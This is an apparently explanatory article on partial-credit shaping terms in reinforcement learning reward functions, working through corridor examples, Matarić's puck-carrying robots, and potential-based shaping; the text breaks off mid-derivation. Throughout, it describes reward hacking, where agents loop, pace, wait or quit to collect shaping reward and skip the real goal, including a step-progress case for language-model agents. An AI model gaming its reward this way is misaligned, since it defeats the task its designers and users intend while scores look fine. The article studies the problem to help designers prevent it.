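# Partial-credit terms in hand-written reward functions and how they change what agents learn

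## What a hand-shaped reward is and why designers write one

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in some environment, and after each action a rule gives it a number, the reward. Training changes the agent's behaviour to increase its total reward. Somebody has to write the rule, and the simplest version rewards only the finished task, which often teaches the agent nothing. Designers therefore add shaping terms, which are small rewards for getting partway (partial credit) or small penalties for distance, delay or standing still. These terms can make a hard task learnable, but they also change the rewards for everything else the agent might do, including things the designer never thought of.

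### The parts of the problem

Suppose the agent is a household robot that has to carry a dirty cup from a desk to the kitchen sink. Its *state* at any moment is where it is, where the cup is, and whether the gripper holds the cup. In each state it takes an *action*, such as rolling forward, turning, or closing the gripper. The *policy*, the part that training changes, is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. The *reward function* gives the agent a number after each step, such as 1 when the cup lands in the sink and 0 otherwise.

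An *episode* is one attempt from start to finish, and the state that ends it is a *terminal state*. An episode can end in success, with the cup in the sink, or in failure, with the cup in pieces on the floor. The agent receives no reward after that. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2011) expresses this by setting the value of every terminal state to zero.

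Training aims at the *return*, the sum of rewards over the episode, usually with later rewards discounted. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, define the return from step $t$ as

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

where $\gamma$, the *discount factor*, is a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 is worth about 0.61 after a delay of 50 steps and about 0.37 after 100, so the robot already earns more for a quick delivery. With $\gamma = 1$, the common choice for language models, a slow delivery is worth as much as a fast one. An *optimal policy* is one with the highest expected return. The word "expected" is there because wheels slip and sensors err, and the same policy can score differently on different days.

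In his lecture slides *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Brad Knox recommends setting learning aside and treating a reward function as a ranking. Together with the discount factor, the reward function ranks every possible policy by expected return, and any change to the reward function may change the order.

### Why a reward for success alone can teach nothing

The cup reward above is *sparse*, meaning that it depends only on final success or failure, so every attempt scores 0 until the first success. An untrained policy acts more or less at random. If success takes one particular sequence of twenty actions, with four choices at each step, random behaviour succeeds about once in 1.1 trillion attempts. The odds are better in a real kitchen because many routes lead to the sink, but they soon become bad again if the grasp has to be right to the centimetre.

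A common kind of learning algorithm makes an action more likely if it led to a higher return than the policy usually gets, and less likely if it led to a lower one. When every attempt has scored 0, the usual return is also 0, so the policy doesn't change, and longer training only gives the robot more chances to succeed by luck. A robot that drops the cup just short of the sink gets the same feedback as one that spins in circles under the desk.

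Occasional success doesn't fully solve this, because the algorithm still has to work out which of many actions deserved the credit. Lu and colleagues give the example of a soccer player who gets credit or punishment only when a goal is scored, after a long sequence of actions. Language models face the same difficulty. According to Yang and colleagues, a language model's reward is typically zero at every intermediate step, with a single score at the end for something like a correct final answer, and this can leave a weak learning signal.

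A *dense* reward varies before the task is finished. If the robot earns a little for each bit of distance it closes, a failed attempt that gets closer scores higher than one that doesn't, so the algorithm can start learning before any attempt succeeds.

### From pigeons to puck-carrying robots

The word "shaping" comes from animal training. *Training Petting Zoo Sheep to Act Like Petting Zoo Sheep* describes shaping as the "differential reinforcement of successive approximations to a target response". This means the trainer first rewards whatever the animal already does that is closest to the desired behaviour, then rewards only behaviour that is slightly closer.

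The psychologist B. F. Skinner first did this by hand in 1943, on the top floor of a flour mill in Minneapolis, where he and two students taught a pigeon to bowl. Peterson, in *The World's First Look at Shaping*, tells the story. Skinner put the word into print in 1951, in an article that explained how to teach a dog to hold its head high. The trainer sights a horizontal line on the far wall, rewards the dog whenever its head rises above the line, and then moves the line up. A writer from *LOOK* magazine turned up with a Dalmatian named Agnes and asked Skinner to make her run up a wall. It took twenty minutes. (Peterson points out that Dalmatians are great jumpers, and that Skinner was lucky in the breed.)

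Once the dog reliably lifts its head to the old height, the trainer stops rewarding that height with food. A term in a reward function normally stays the same throughout training, so the partial achievement that earned credit on the first day still earns it on the last. Designers can fade a term out over time, which Knox lists among the safer methods, but they have to decide to do it, because no trainer is watching for an agent that has learned to collect the partial credit.

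Roboticists took up the idea in the 1990s. Lu and colleagues list the early applications, including a robot that Gullapalli and Barto trained to press keys on a keyboard in 1992 and a simulated cyclist that Randløv and Alstrøm taught to ride to a goal in 1998. Dorigo and Colombetti (1994), in *Robot shaping*, trained agents both in simulation and on real robots, and got the best results when the agent's architecture and the training strategy both matched the structure of the target behaviour. Saksida, Raymond and Touretzky (1997), in *Shaping robot behavior using principles from instrumental conditioning*, followed animal learning most closely. They built a model of how animals learn from the consequences of their actions and used it to teach a robot several tasks, all starting from one innate behaviour.

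In *Interaction and Intelligent Behavior*, an MIT doctoral thesis, Matarić (1994) wrote the shaping terms as formulas and compared them on physical robots. Up to four wheeled robots with grippers had to find pucks and carry them to a home region. Each robot chose among four built-in behaviours (wandering, homing, dispersing and resting) based on four yes-or-no conditions: whether it held a puck, whether it was at home, whether another robot was near, and whether its internal clock showed night. The sixteen possible situations and four behaviours give a table of 64 entries. Even with a table this small, rewarding delivery alone left most of the correct policy unlearned.

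So Matarić added rewards for events. Grasping a puck, dropping one at home and "waking up" at home all earned something, while dropping a puck or waking up anywhere else cost something. On top of these came *progress estimators*, which give reward while a behaviour is still under way. One general form is

$$R_p = m \text{ if the robot makes progress}, \quad n \text{ if it does not}, \qquad m > 0,\ n < 0,$$

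and it applies only under conditions where that kind of progress is relevant. The estimator for avoiding other robots had this form, so a robot that stood still beside a neighbour paid for it. The estimator for homing was gentler. It rewarded a puck-carrying robot for moving nearer to home, charged it for moving away, and gave nothing for staying put.

A robot that wanders at random with a puck may reach the home region by luck, and a reward at that moment strengthens wandering. A steady reward for approaching home reduces the effect of that accident, which was part of the reason for using one. In *Learning in Multi-Robot Systems* (1996), Matarić described the estimators that provide such rewards as "partial internal critics". She also observed that reinforcement learning tends to hide the designer's knowledge of a task inside the reward function, which is a fair description of shaping in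 general.

The experiment ran twenty trials of fifteen minutes for each of three set-ups and measured how much of the correct policy, worked out beforehand by hand, the robots had learned:

| Reward | Share of the correct policy learned |
|---|---|
| Delivery only | at most 1/3 |
| Several events | at least 1/2 |
| Several events plus progress estimators | at least 2/3 |

These figures don't isolate the effect of the reward. The delivery-only robots ran a standard algorithm called Q-learning, while the others added up the rewards for each pairing of condition and behaviour, so the rise from a third to a half could come from the change of algorithm as well as the change of reward. The progress estimators also ended any behaviour that wasn't making progress, which changed how the robots explored as well as the rewards they received. The best-equipped group provides stronger evidence. Those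 robots quickly learned what to do while carrying a puck, where an estimator guided them, but took longer to learn how to find pucks, where none did.

### What the designer wants, what the designer measures, what the agent earns

Matarić thought reward design was perhaps the hardest part of setting up a reinforcement learning system, and complained that people seldom discussed it. Much of the difficulty is that three things have to match.

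The designer's goal, the task metric and the written reward are three different things. For the cup robot, the goal is a tidy desk and no new mess. The *task metric* is the measure of success that the designer can count, such as the share of cups in the sink within ten minutes. The written reward is the formula whose value training increases. A robot that spills coffee on the carpet on its way to the sink does perfectly on the metric but fails to meet the goal. A robot that gets a bonus for every grasp, and so repeatedly picks the cup up and puts it down, does well on the written reward and badly on the metric.

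*Reward hacking*, also called specification gaming, means scoring well on the written reward while failing at what the designer wanted. In *Specification gaming*, a post from the AI company DeepMind, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define it as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". They attribute this behaviour to the specification, not the learning algorithm. A better algorithm can even make the problem worse, since it may find an intricate solution that a poorer one would have missed. Badly designed shaping is one of several causes they discuss, and their example is a racing boat that circled to hit the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the course.

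Reward hacking differs from plain failure because the score looks fine. A robot that never learns to grasp scores badly on everything, and its designer will notice. But a designer who tracks only the return can't see reward hacking, which is the practical reason for keeping a task metric separate from the reward.

Even a reward function without shaping can be misaligned. Knox calls a reward function aligned if it ranks outcomes, and gambles between outcomes, as the people concerned would. Suppose a reward function gives a self-driving car 10 for a successful trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. It ranks the three outcomes correctly, but a policy that succeeds nine times in ten and crashes the tenth has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, which is higher than the 0 for staying parked. Most people would rather leave the car parked, so the reward function ranks this gamble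 wrongly.

Shaping makes the specification harder because the same number must both define the task and give hints about how to do it. Knox would keep these in separate functions, but notes that in practice most problems have only one reward function, with the shaping already mixed in. His rule is "Specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them", and he cites the field's two best-known textbooks in support. Sutton and Barto, who wrote one of them, would rather put knowledge about good behaviour into the agent's starting policy or its initial estimates of value. This is sound advice, but a designer who has no good starting policy to offer must still rely on the agent finding the reward by chance. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) offers a partial solution, a form of shaping that provably leaves the optimal policies unchanged. A designer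 who adds terms without checking that they take this form has no such guarantee.

### The usual terms

A few terms recur in reward functions for robots, games and simulated cars. In the table, $d$ is the distance to the goal before a step, $d'$ is the distance after it, and $b$ and $c$ are positive numbers the designer picks.

| Term | Reward at each step | Example for the cup robot |
|---|---|---|
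| One-off milestone bonus | $b$ the first time in an episode, 0 after that | first grasp of the cup |
| Repeatable event bonus | $b$ every time the event happens | every grasp of the cup |
| Progress bonus | $c\,(d - d')$ | getting nearer to the sink |
| Closeness bonus | $c\,/\,(1 + d')$ | being near the sink |
| Distance penalty | $-c\,d'$ | being far from the sink |
| Time penalty | $-c$ until the episode ends | every step taken |
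| Idleness penalty | $-c$ if the agent has not moved, otherwise 0 | standing still |
| Survival bonus | $c$ for every step that does not end the episode | not having broken the cup yet |

Some of these terms are easy to confuse. For a milestone bonus, the program has to record that it has already given the reward; otherwise the milestone becomes a repeatable event. A progress bonus depends on the change in distance, while a closeness bonus depends on the distance itself, so the agent receives it on every step it stays nearby. The progress bonus in the table also subtracts reward when the agent retreats, but many designers write a one-sided version, such as Knox's grid-world example, which gives 1 for every action towards the goal and 0 for any other. A time penalty is the same at every step, so by itself it provides no information about direction.

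Published reward functions usually combine several terms. Among the driving papers that Knox reviews, Isele and colleagues (2018) subtract 0.01 per step and 10 for a collision, and add 1 for getting through an intersection. Min and colleagues (2019) add 0.5 for overtaking another vehicle and subtract 0.25 for changing lanes, and they also include a speed term and a collision penalty.

To combine terms, the designer multiplies each by a weight and adds everything up:

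$$R = R_{\text{task}} + w_1 f_1 + w_2 f_2 + \dots$$

where each $f$ is one of the terms above. Suppose the cup robot gets 10 for a delivery and 0.5 for each metre of progress, and pays 0.01 per step and another 0.1 for any step on which it stands still. A step that brings it 0.3 metres closer to the sink earns 0.15 − 0.01 = 0.14. A step spent standing still earns −0.11. A direct trip of 12 metres in 40 steps comes to 6 − 0.4 + 10 = 15.6, ignoring discounting.

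The choice of weights doesn't always matter much. Matarić tried different ones and found that learning was no faster or more stable, which she attributed to the subgoals of puck-collecting being independent of each other. When the terms do compete, the weights determine how much of one is worth giving up to gain more of another. The learning algorithm receives only the total, such as 0.14 or −0.11, without a breakdown of how much came from the task itself and how much from partial credit.

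## What theory says about each kind of partial credit

A shaping term changes the optimal policy when the reward it adds for a detour, a loop or an early exit exceeds what the agent loses by delaying or giving up the goal. This threshold can be calculated exactly in a corridor of five cells, numbered 0 to 4. The agent starts in cell 0 and on each step moves one cell left or right or stays where it is. Entering cell 4 gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode. Walking straight there takes four steps, so with γ = 0.9 the reward is discounted over three steps of delay and is worth 10 × 0.9³ = 7.29. There is no other reward yet, so the straight walk is optimal.

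The calculations assume that the agent has found the best policy and that the episode has no time limit. They all depend on how much delay reduces the value of a reward. An agent in cell 3 can get the goal's reward of 10 immediately. If it wastes one step first, that reward is worth 9, and if it wastes two, 8.1. *ProCredit* (2026), a paper on training language-model agents, gives the general rule that an extra turn that changes nothing lowers the return by (1 − γ) times the discounted value of all the rewards that come after it. With γ = 0.9, each wasted step reduces the value of those later rewards by a tenth.

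### A bonus for every step towards the goal

Suppose each step to the right earns a bonus $b$ and a step to the left costs nothing. From cell 3 the agent can finish, which pays 10 + $b$. It can also step back to cell 2 for nothing, step forward again for $b$, and pace between the two cells forever. Pacing earns the bonus on every second step, so it is worth

$$0.9b + 0.9^3b + 0.9^5b + \dots = \frac{0.9b}{1 - 0.81} \approx 4.74b.$$

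Pacing is worth more than finishing when 4.74$b$ > 10 + $b$, or $b$ > 2.68. At $b$ = 3, pacing is worth 14.2 and finishing is worth 13. The agent therefore walks right for three cells, as the designer intended, but then paces instead of taking the last step.

With γ = 0.99, pacing is worth 49.7$b$ and the break-even point falls to 0.21, about 2% of the goal reward. With γ = 1, delay does not reduce the goal reward's value, so any positive bonus makes pacing worth more than reaching the goal. Knox asks whether an agent that maximises its expected return in his undiscounted grid world will ever terminate, and it will not.

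Designers still write one-sided progress terms. The robot arm in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) has to reach a target without hitting pillars, and it earns a bonus for any reduction in distance but no added penalty when the distance grows. The stated reason is that the arm sometimes has to move away from the target to get around a pillar. But a two-sided bonus allows for that too. Without discounting, the arm regains on the way back whatever reward it lost moving away, so a detour carries no net penalty and a loop earns no net reward. With discounting, the cancellation needs a small correction, which potential-based shaping supplies. The arm is also penalized for its distance from the target at every step, so a loop under the one-sided bonus would have to earn enough to offset that penalty.

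### A one-off bonus off the route

Now suppose a side cell next to cell 0 gives a bonus $b$ on the first visit only. Going in and coming back takes two steps, which reduces the value of the walk to the goal from 7.29 to 7.29 × 0.81 = 5.90. The detour gives a higher return if $b$ + 5.90 > 7.29, or $b$ > 1.39.

Beyond it, the agent collects the bonus, comes back and walks to the goal, taking six steps instead of four. It doesn't loop, because a second visit earns nothing. The number of successes stays the same, so a designer will notice the detour only by also timing the agent. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) likewise point out in *When LLM Reward Design Fails* that a one-time milestone bonus avoids repeated accumulation but can still change which trajectories score best.

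The milestone's position matters as well as its size. If the same side cell is beside cell 3, its bonus must be more than 1.90 to draw the agent off the route, because a detour from there delays a larger reward. A one-off bonus in cell 2, which is on the route, does no harm at any size, because the agent can't reach the goal without collecting it.

### A bonus for being close

Suppose every step that ends in cell 3 gives a closeness bonus of $c$. An agent that waits there forever collects $c$ + 0.9$c$ + 0.81$c$ + … = 10$c$, while finishing gives 10, so waiting is better when $c$ is above 1. Waiting and then finishing is never the best plan, because the agent faces the same choice after each step, and if waiting one more step is better now, it will be better next time.

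The more common formula, $c/(1 + d')$, gives some reward everywhere and the most at the goal. It gives $c/2$ in cell 3 and the full $c$ on the final step. Waiting is then worth $5c$ and finishing is worth $10 + c$, so the break-even point rises to 2.5. A survival bonus of $c$ has a break-even point of 1, like the bonus in cell 3, and differs only in that the agent can collect it without walking there.

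Language-model agents raise the same problem when a designer rewards them for the subgoals they have completed so far. *ViStep-RL* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2026) trains agents that inspect images over many steps, and a checking program tracks what share of a task's subgoals the agent has verified. One possible reward equals that share at every step. Suppose a task has ten equal subgoals, the last of which is giving the answer, and a limit of 32 steps. An agent that completes nine subgoals on the first step and never answers receives a total reward of 32 × 0.9 = 28.8. An agent that progresses steadily and answers on the last step receives 16.5. The gap grows in proportion to the length of the episode.

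In this comparison, the reward ranks the two agents wrongly, though neither has the best policy. An agent that stalled and then answered with its last action would collect 28.9. Knowing the time limit can make a waiting agent return to the goal, but only at the last moment.

Rewarding the same progress repeatedly also multiplies any error in measuring it. Chen and colleagues show that if the checker is off by up to $\varepsilon$ at each step, the total reward over $T$ steps can be off by $T\varepsilon$. If the agent is rewarded only for changes in progress, the total is off by at most $2\varepsilon$.

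### A penalty for time

A time penalty of $c$ per step encourages the agent to finish quickly and gives it no incentive to loop. In a corridor where the goal is the only way out, the penalty never changes the best policy, because staying forever incurs a total penalty of $10c$ and walking to the goal always incurs less.

Suppose, however, that there is a pit beside cell 0, and that falling in ends the episode with no further penalty. Quitting costs one step, so its return is −$c$. The walk returns

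$$7.29 - (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729)\,c = 7.29 - 3.44c.$$

Quitting gives a higher return than reaching the goal when $c$ is above 2.99, but this threshold depends on the length of the corridor. If the goal is 20 steps away, it is worth 1.35 at the start, the penalties on the way add up to 8.78$c$, and the threshold falls to 0.17. A penalty of 0.5 that is harmless in the short corridor would therefore send the agent into the pit in the long one.

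Training can make this worse. An agent that hasn't yet learned the route wanders, so it needs many more steps to reach the goal than the optimal policy does. Falling into the pit may then earn a higher return than anything else the agent has learned to do, even when the penalty is below the theoretical break-even point.

The obvious remedy is to charge for failure. If falling into the pit costs an extra 10, the break-even points rise to 7.09 for the short corridor and 1.46 for the long one. Zhou, Raman and colleagues (2022), in *Tiered Reward*, give a rule that works without knowing the distance:

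$$r_{\text{failure}} < \frac{r_{\text{ordinary}}}{1 - \gamma} < r_{\text{goal}}$$

The middle term is the value of wandering among ordinary states forever, which must be higher than the value of failing and lower than the value of succeeding. With a time penalty of 0.5 and γ = 0.9, wandering forever is worth −5, so the penalty for stepping into the pit must be greater than 5. The right-hand half of the rule also gives the break-even point for a survival bonus $c$, which is 1 because 10$c$ must stay below 10.

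The rule is stricter than any particular corridor requires, but merely ranking the outcomes correctly is a poor substitute. Zhou and colleagues tested this on a small textbook grid with a goal and a patch of lava. They drew 1,000 random reward functions that gave lava the lowest reward, an ordinary cell a higher one and the goal the highest. In 90.5% of cases, some other policy both reached the goal sooner and avoided the lava better than the resulting policy. That percentage depends on how they drew the rewards, but one of their examples shows why correct ranking can fail. With −1 for lava, −0.9 for an ordinary cell and 0 for the goal, two steps on ordinary cells bring a larger penalty than one step in lava.

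Time penalties risk making the agent quit, but designers use them because they can greatly speed up learning. Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022), in *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, explain why, drawing on a 1993 analysis by Koenig and Simmons. A typical learner starts with an estimate of zero for every action. If each step carries a penalty, the actions it has tried soon look worse than the ones it hasn't, so it tries new ones. Learning time grows roughly with the square of the number of states under a step penalty, but can grow exponentially when the only reward is at the goal. Sowerby and colleagues also kept the rewards for intermediate states negative in their dense design, which prevents those states from becoming more attractive than the goal. A subgoal with a reward of −0.7 where other cells give −1 still guides the agent, and no loop through it can increase the total reward.

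### A penalty for standing still

An idleness penalty is the natural response to an agent that waits, and it sometimes works. With a closeness bonus of 1.2 in cell 3, waiting is worth 12. A penalty of 0.3 for standing still reduces that to 9, which is less than the 10 for finishing, so the agent goes back to finishing.

But the agent can also avoid the idleness penalty by pacing between cells 3 and 2. Pacing is worth 4.74$c$, because the agent collects the closeness bonus on every second step. When $c$ is above 2.11, pacing is worth more than finishing, and no idleness penalty, however large, will get the agent to the goal. With a survival bonus, the penalty doesn't help at all, because a pacing agent keeps the whole bonus.

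An agent that stands still out of caution can avoid an idleness penalty in the same way. Suppose there are obstacles beyond cell 1, and the expected collision penalties lower the return from the walk to −2. The agent does better by standing in cell 0, which earns 0. If the designer adds an idleness penalty of 0.5, standing still has a total return of −5, which is worse than the walk. But instead of walking, the agent shuffles between cells 0 and 1, which avoids the penalty and still earns 0.

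*Language-Guided Hierarchical Locomotion for Small-Scale Bipedal Robots* (2026) describes a maze reward with terms to address this problem and a related one. The robot gets 0.02 per step for moving forward faster than 5 centimetres a second, so that it doesn't stand still to avoid collision penalties. A separate penalty discourages spinning, which the policy otherwise tends to learn at gaps in the walls. A robot driving in circles would still earn the motion bonus, but without discounting it would need 5,000 steps to match the reward of 100 for reaching the goal.

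A reward function can also define idleness by place. *Sight Over Site* (2025) penalises an inspection robot for staying within a small neighbourhood for more than three steps in a row. The penalty still applies if the robot turns on the spot or paces between two adjacent cells, but the robot can avoid it by moving in a wider circuit.

### Why small terms can win

An agent maximises a total, so the size of a term matters only together with how often the agent can collect it, how long the episode can last and how steeply the discount factor shrinks later rewards. Discounting affects loops and exits in opposite ways:

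| Term | What the agent does beyond the break-even point | Break-even, γ = 0.9 | Break-even, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus per step towards the goal | paces beside the goal | 2.68 | 0.21 |
| One-off bonus beside cell 0 | makes a two-step detour | 1.39 | 0.19 |
| Bonus per step in cell 3 | waits there | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Time penalty, goal 4 steps away | quits | 2.99 | 3.30 |
| Time penalty, goal 20 steps away | quits | 0.17 | 0.48 |

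A patient agent (one with γ close to 1) is more likely to get stuck in a loop, because it values the bonuses it will collect much later. But it also values a distant goal, so it is less likely to choose the pit. A designer therefore can't fix both problems by adjusting γ.

Discounting can keep an agent from the goal even without shaping. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues, 2026) describes a corridor of six cells in which a step from the first cell carries a penalty of 1, a step from the second a penalty of 2, and so on. The total penalty for reaching the goal is 15. Pushing against the wall in the first cell carries a penalty of 1 per step forever, so its total is infinite without discounting. With a discount factor of 0.9, the total is 10 for the wall and 11.4 for the walk, so the optimal policy never leaves the first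 cell. The same holds for any discount factor below about 0.916.

Even adding the same constant to every reward can be harmful when episodes vary in length. Knox points out that such a shift leaves the optimal policies unchanged if all trajectories have the same length, which is not true of tasks that end on success or failure. In those tasks, a positive constant acts as a survival bonus and a negative one as a time penalty. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tasks for learning algorithms, illustrates this with three states. The agent can alternate between two of them until time runs out, or move to the third and end the episode. It should keep alternating if every step gives +1 and end the episode if every step gives −1.

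The effect also appears in larger tasks. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) compares positive and negative versions of a reward learned from demonstrations. Agents given positive rewards failed in every environment and always ran to the time limit. Agents given negative rewards did well where completing the task was the only way to end an episode. In a task with several possible endings, they finished sooner but succeeded less often than agents whose rewards had neither bias.

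Loops have attracted the most attention. Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, call them the "positive circuits" problem. With γ = 1, a loop with any net gain has an infinite return, so no finite goal reward can outweigh it. At γ = 0.99, a loop that averages 0.5 per step still has a return of about 50. They studied rewards from people who had pressed one key for +1 and another for −1 while teaching a simulated car to rock its way up a hill. People tend to give more praise than punishment, which makes profitable loops likely. Knox and Stone trained agents on models of 19 people's rewards. With γ = 1, all 19 agents ended with the worst possible task score, yet each collected more predicted reward per episode than it did with γ = 0. The people had taught an agent that considered only immediate reward, which may have affected how they used the keys. *OVRL-V2* (2023) reports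 a loop in a hand-written reward, where a navigation agent kept entering and leaving the area around its goal.

Chen and colleagues prove exactly which progress rewards are free of such loops when there is no discounting. When the reward for a step depends only on the agent's progress before and after it, every closed loop nets zero if and only if the reward is a difference, $h(\text{after}) - h(\text{before})$, for some function $h$. If the reward is such a difference, the terms cancel around the loop. For the converse, define $h(x)$ as the reward for going from no progress to $x$. A round trip must net zero, so going from $x$ back to no progress must give $-h(x)$. A trip from no progress to $x$, then to $y$, and back to no progress must also net zero, so the step from $x$ to $y$ must give $h(y) - h(x)$.

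### Rewarding a means as if it were an end

Being in cell 3 is only a means to reaching the goal next to it. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) ask how much reward for a means is enough to ruin the outcome. Their three-state model fits the cup robot. In the *common state*, the robot has no cup and earns 0. On each step that it looks for a cup, it finds one with a small probability ε. Holding a cup is the *instrumental goal*, where the robot earns −1 per step and can either keep holding the cup or deliver it. Delivery is the *terminal goal*, which earns a large reward $M$, after which the robot returns to the common state.

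Success is the average reward per step over unlimited time, without discounting. A robot that always looks for cups and delivers them averages ε($M$ − 1)/(1 + 2ε), or 0.97 if $M$ = 100 and ε = 0.01. The worst possible policy is to find a cup and hold it forever, which averages −1. Marklund and colleagues call that outcome severe misalignment.

Now suppose the written reward pays $r$ for holding a cup, where the true reward is −1, and is otherwise correct. Holding forever averages $r$, while delivering averages ε($r$ + $M$)/(1 + 2ε). Holding wins when

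$$r > \frac{\varepsilon M}{1 + \varepsilon},$$

or 0.99 with these numbers. A reward of 1 for the means, a hundredth of the reward for the end, takes the robot from nearly the best average to the worst.

Their main theorem covers reward functions that mix up reward and value more generally. The *value* $V_*(s)$ of a state is the future reward the best policy can expect from it, relative to the long-run average. A written reward $\hat r$ *conflates* the true reward $r$ with value if

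$$c\,\hat r + k = (1 - \beta)\,r + \beta V_*$$

for some positive $c$, some constant $k$, and some β above 0 and at most 1. The constants only rescale and shift the reward, and β is the degree of conflation. The theorem states that for any fixed minimum degree, however small, every optimal policy for $\hat r$ is severely misaligned if $M$ is large enough and ε small enough. The proof uses ε < β/3 and $M$ > 9/β², so a conflation of 10% is enough whenever ε is below 0.033 and $M$ above 900.

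These bounds are conservative. With $M$ = 100 and ε = 0.01, the equations give a threshold of only about 2%. The threshold is this low because holding a cup is one step from delivering it and so has almost as high a value, about 97 against 99 when the common state counts as 0. Even a small share of that value outweighs what the agent loses by holding the cup.

Marklund and colleagues identify two features of the environment that make this possible. The first is states with a high reward that the agent can't visit often. The second is states with a high value but a low reward that the agent can visit as often as it likes. The corridor is an extreme case of the first, because the episode ends the first time the agent reaches the goal.

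The theorem covers only the three-state model, and Marklund and colleagues expect their definition of conflation to be too strict for real settings. Calling the outcome "severe" also assumes that holding the cup does damage, whereas an agent waiting in cell 3 merely achieves nothing. Discounting weakens the result a little. With γ = 0.99, the robot stops delivering only when the reward for holding exceeds about 1.97, which is still only 2% of $M$.

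The same equations show that rewarding a means does no harm below the break-even point, because the best policy doesn't change. The break-even point is high if the end is easy to repeat. With ε = 1, the robot finds a new cup at once, and the reward for holding one would have to exceed 50 to change the best policy. If the robot couldn't keep holding the cup, it would have to deliver it, however large the reward for holding.

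A designer can also reward every useful action without changing the best policy by using each action's *optimal advantage* as its reward. This is the return the action leads to, assuming the best behaviour afterwards, minus the return from the best action available. In cell 3 of the original corridor it is 0 for finishing, −1 for waiting and −1.9 for stepping back. The best action always scores 0 and every other action scores less, so no loop can earn a positive total. Marklund and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Knox and others which found that this reward preserves the optimal policies, but that agents did poorly when the learned reward only approximated it. Knox's slides include a crude hand-written version, which gives 0 for an action towards the goal and −1 for any other. Knox also asks there what happens if somebody moves the goal or the designer was wrong about which actions lead to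 it. A designer would already have to know the best action in every state to write down the exact optimal advantage.

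## What theory says about shaping that preserves the best strategy

Potential-based shaping requires much less knowledge of the task than the optimal advantage does. The designer gives each state a number Φ, its *potential*, which expresses how promising the state looks. On top of the task reward, a step from state $s$ to state $s'$ then earns

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

the discounted potential of the new state minus the potential of the old one. Ng and colleagues proved that a policy is optimal with this term if and only if it is optimal without it. This property is *policy invariance*, and it holds for any choice of numbers, including foolish ones. The course notes *Reward Shaping* credit Porteus with a similar result in 1975, under the name "transformation method".

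### Why the added rewards cancel

Suppose an agent passes through the states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_N$. It gains the potential of $s_1$ when it arrives there and loses it again when it leaves. After discounting, the gain is $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ and the loss is also $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$. The same happens at every state in between, so the sum telescopes, and only the two ends remain:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

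If the episode never ends, the term $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$ goes to 0 as $N$ grows, provided γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. If the episode ends, the designer has to set the potential of the final state to 0. Either way, the total discounted shaping reward is $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy's return from that start changes by the same amount, so the whole ranking of policies stays the same. This holds even when outcomes are random, because the intermediate potentials cancel within each sequence of states.

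In the five-cell corridor, let the potential be the cell number, with 0 at the goal. With γ = 0.9, the direct walk earns:

| Step | Task reward | Shaping term | Total | Discounted to the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 | 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.900 |
| 1 to 2 | 0 | 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.720 |
| 2 to 3 | 0 | 0.9 × 3 − 2 = 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.567 |
| 3 to 4 | 10 | 0.9 × 0 − 3 = −3 | 7.0 | 5.103 |

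The last column adds up to 7.29, the same as the walk's total before shaping. The agent now gets its first reward on its first step instead of its fourth, and a deduction at the end cancels the extra reward.

Pacing between cells 0 and 1 earns 0.9 on the way out and −1 on the way back. The −1 comes one step later, so it is discounted to −0.9, and each round trip totals 0. Starting from cell 3, pacing beside the goal, which the one-sided bonus rewarded so heavily, is now worth −3, while finishing is worth 7. Without shaping, they were worth 0 and 10, so the gap is still 10.

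A loop can earn shaping reward. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that the sum proves only that no policy can get ahead of the others by looping. Suppose the potential is minus the distance to the goal, so that it is −4 in cell 0. An agent that stands still there earns 0.9 × (−4) + 4 = 0.4 on every step, for a discounted total of 4 if it never moves. A designer who saw this in a log might mistake it for a bug. But shaping also adds 4 to the return from walking to the goal, bringing it to 11.29, which is still 7.29 more than the return from standing still.

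Leaving out the discount factor, on the other hand, is a bug. Parr (2024), in *Shaping*, a lecture at Brown University, mentions that people sometimes do this. The simplified term $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ equals the correct one plus $(1-\gamma)\Phi(s')$, a small bonus on every step for being close to the goal. Suppose the potential is four times the cell number, and again 0 at the goal. In cell 3, finishing is worth 10 − 12 = −2. With the correct term, each step of waiting gives −1.2, so waiting forever is worth −12 and the agent finishes. With the simplified term, waiting gives 0, so the agent stays in cell 3 forever. If γ = 1, the two versions are identical.

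### The same result, one action at a time

The telescoping sum compares whole policies. Another proof compares the actions available in a single state. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. These values satisfy the *Bellman equation*,

$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[R + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\big],$$

so an action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. Now subtract Φ(s) from both sides, and on the right both add and subtract γΦ(s′):

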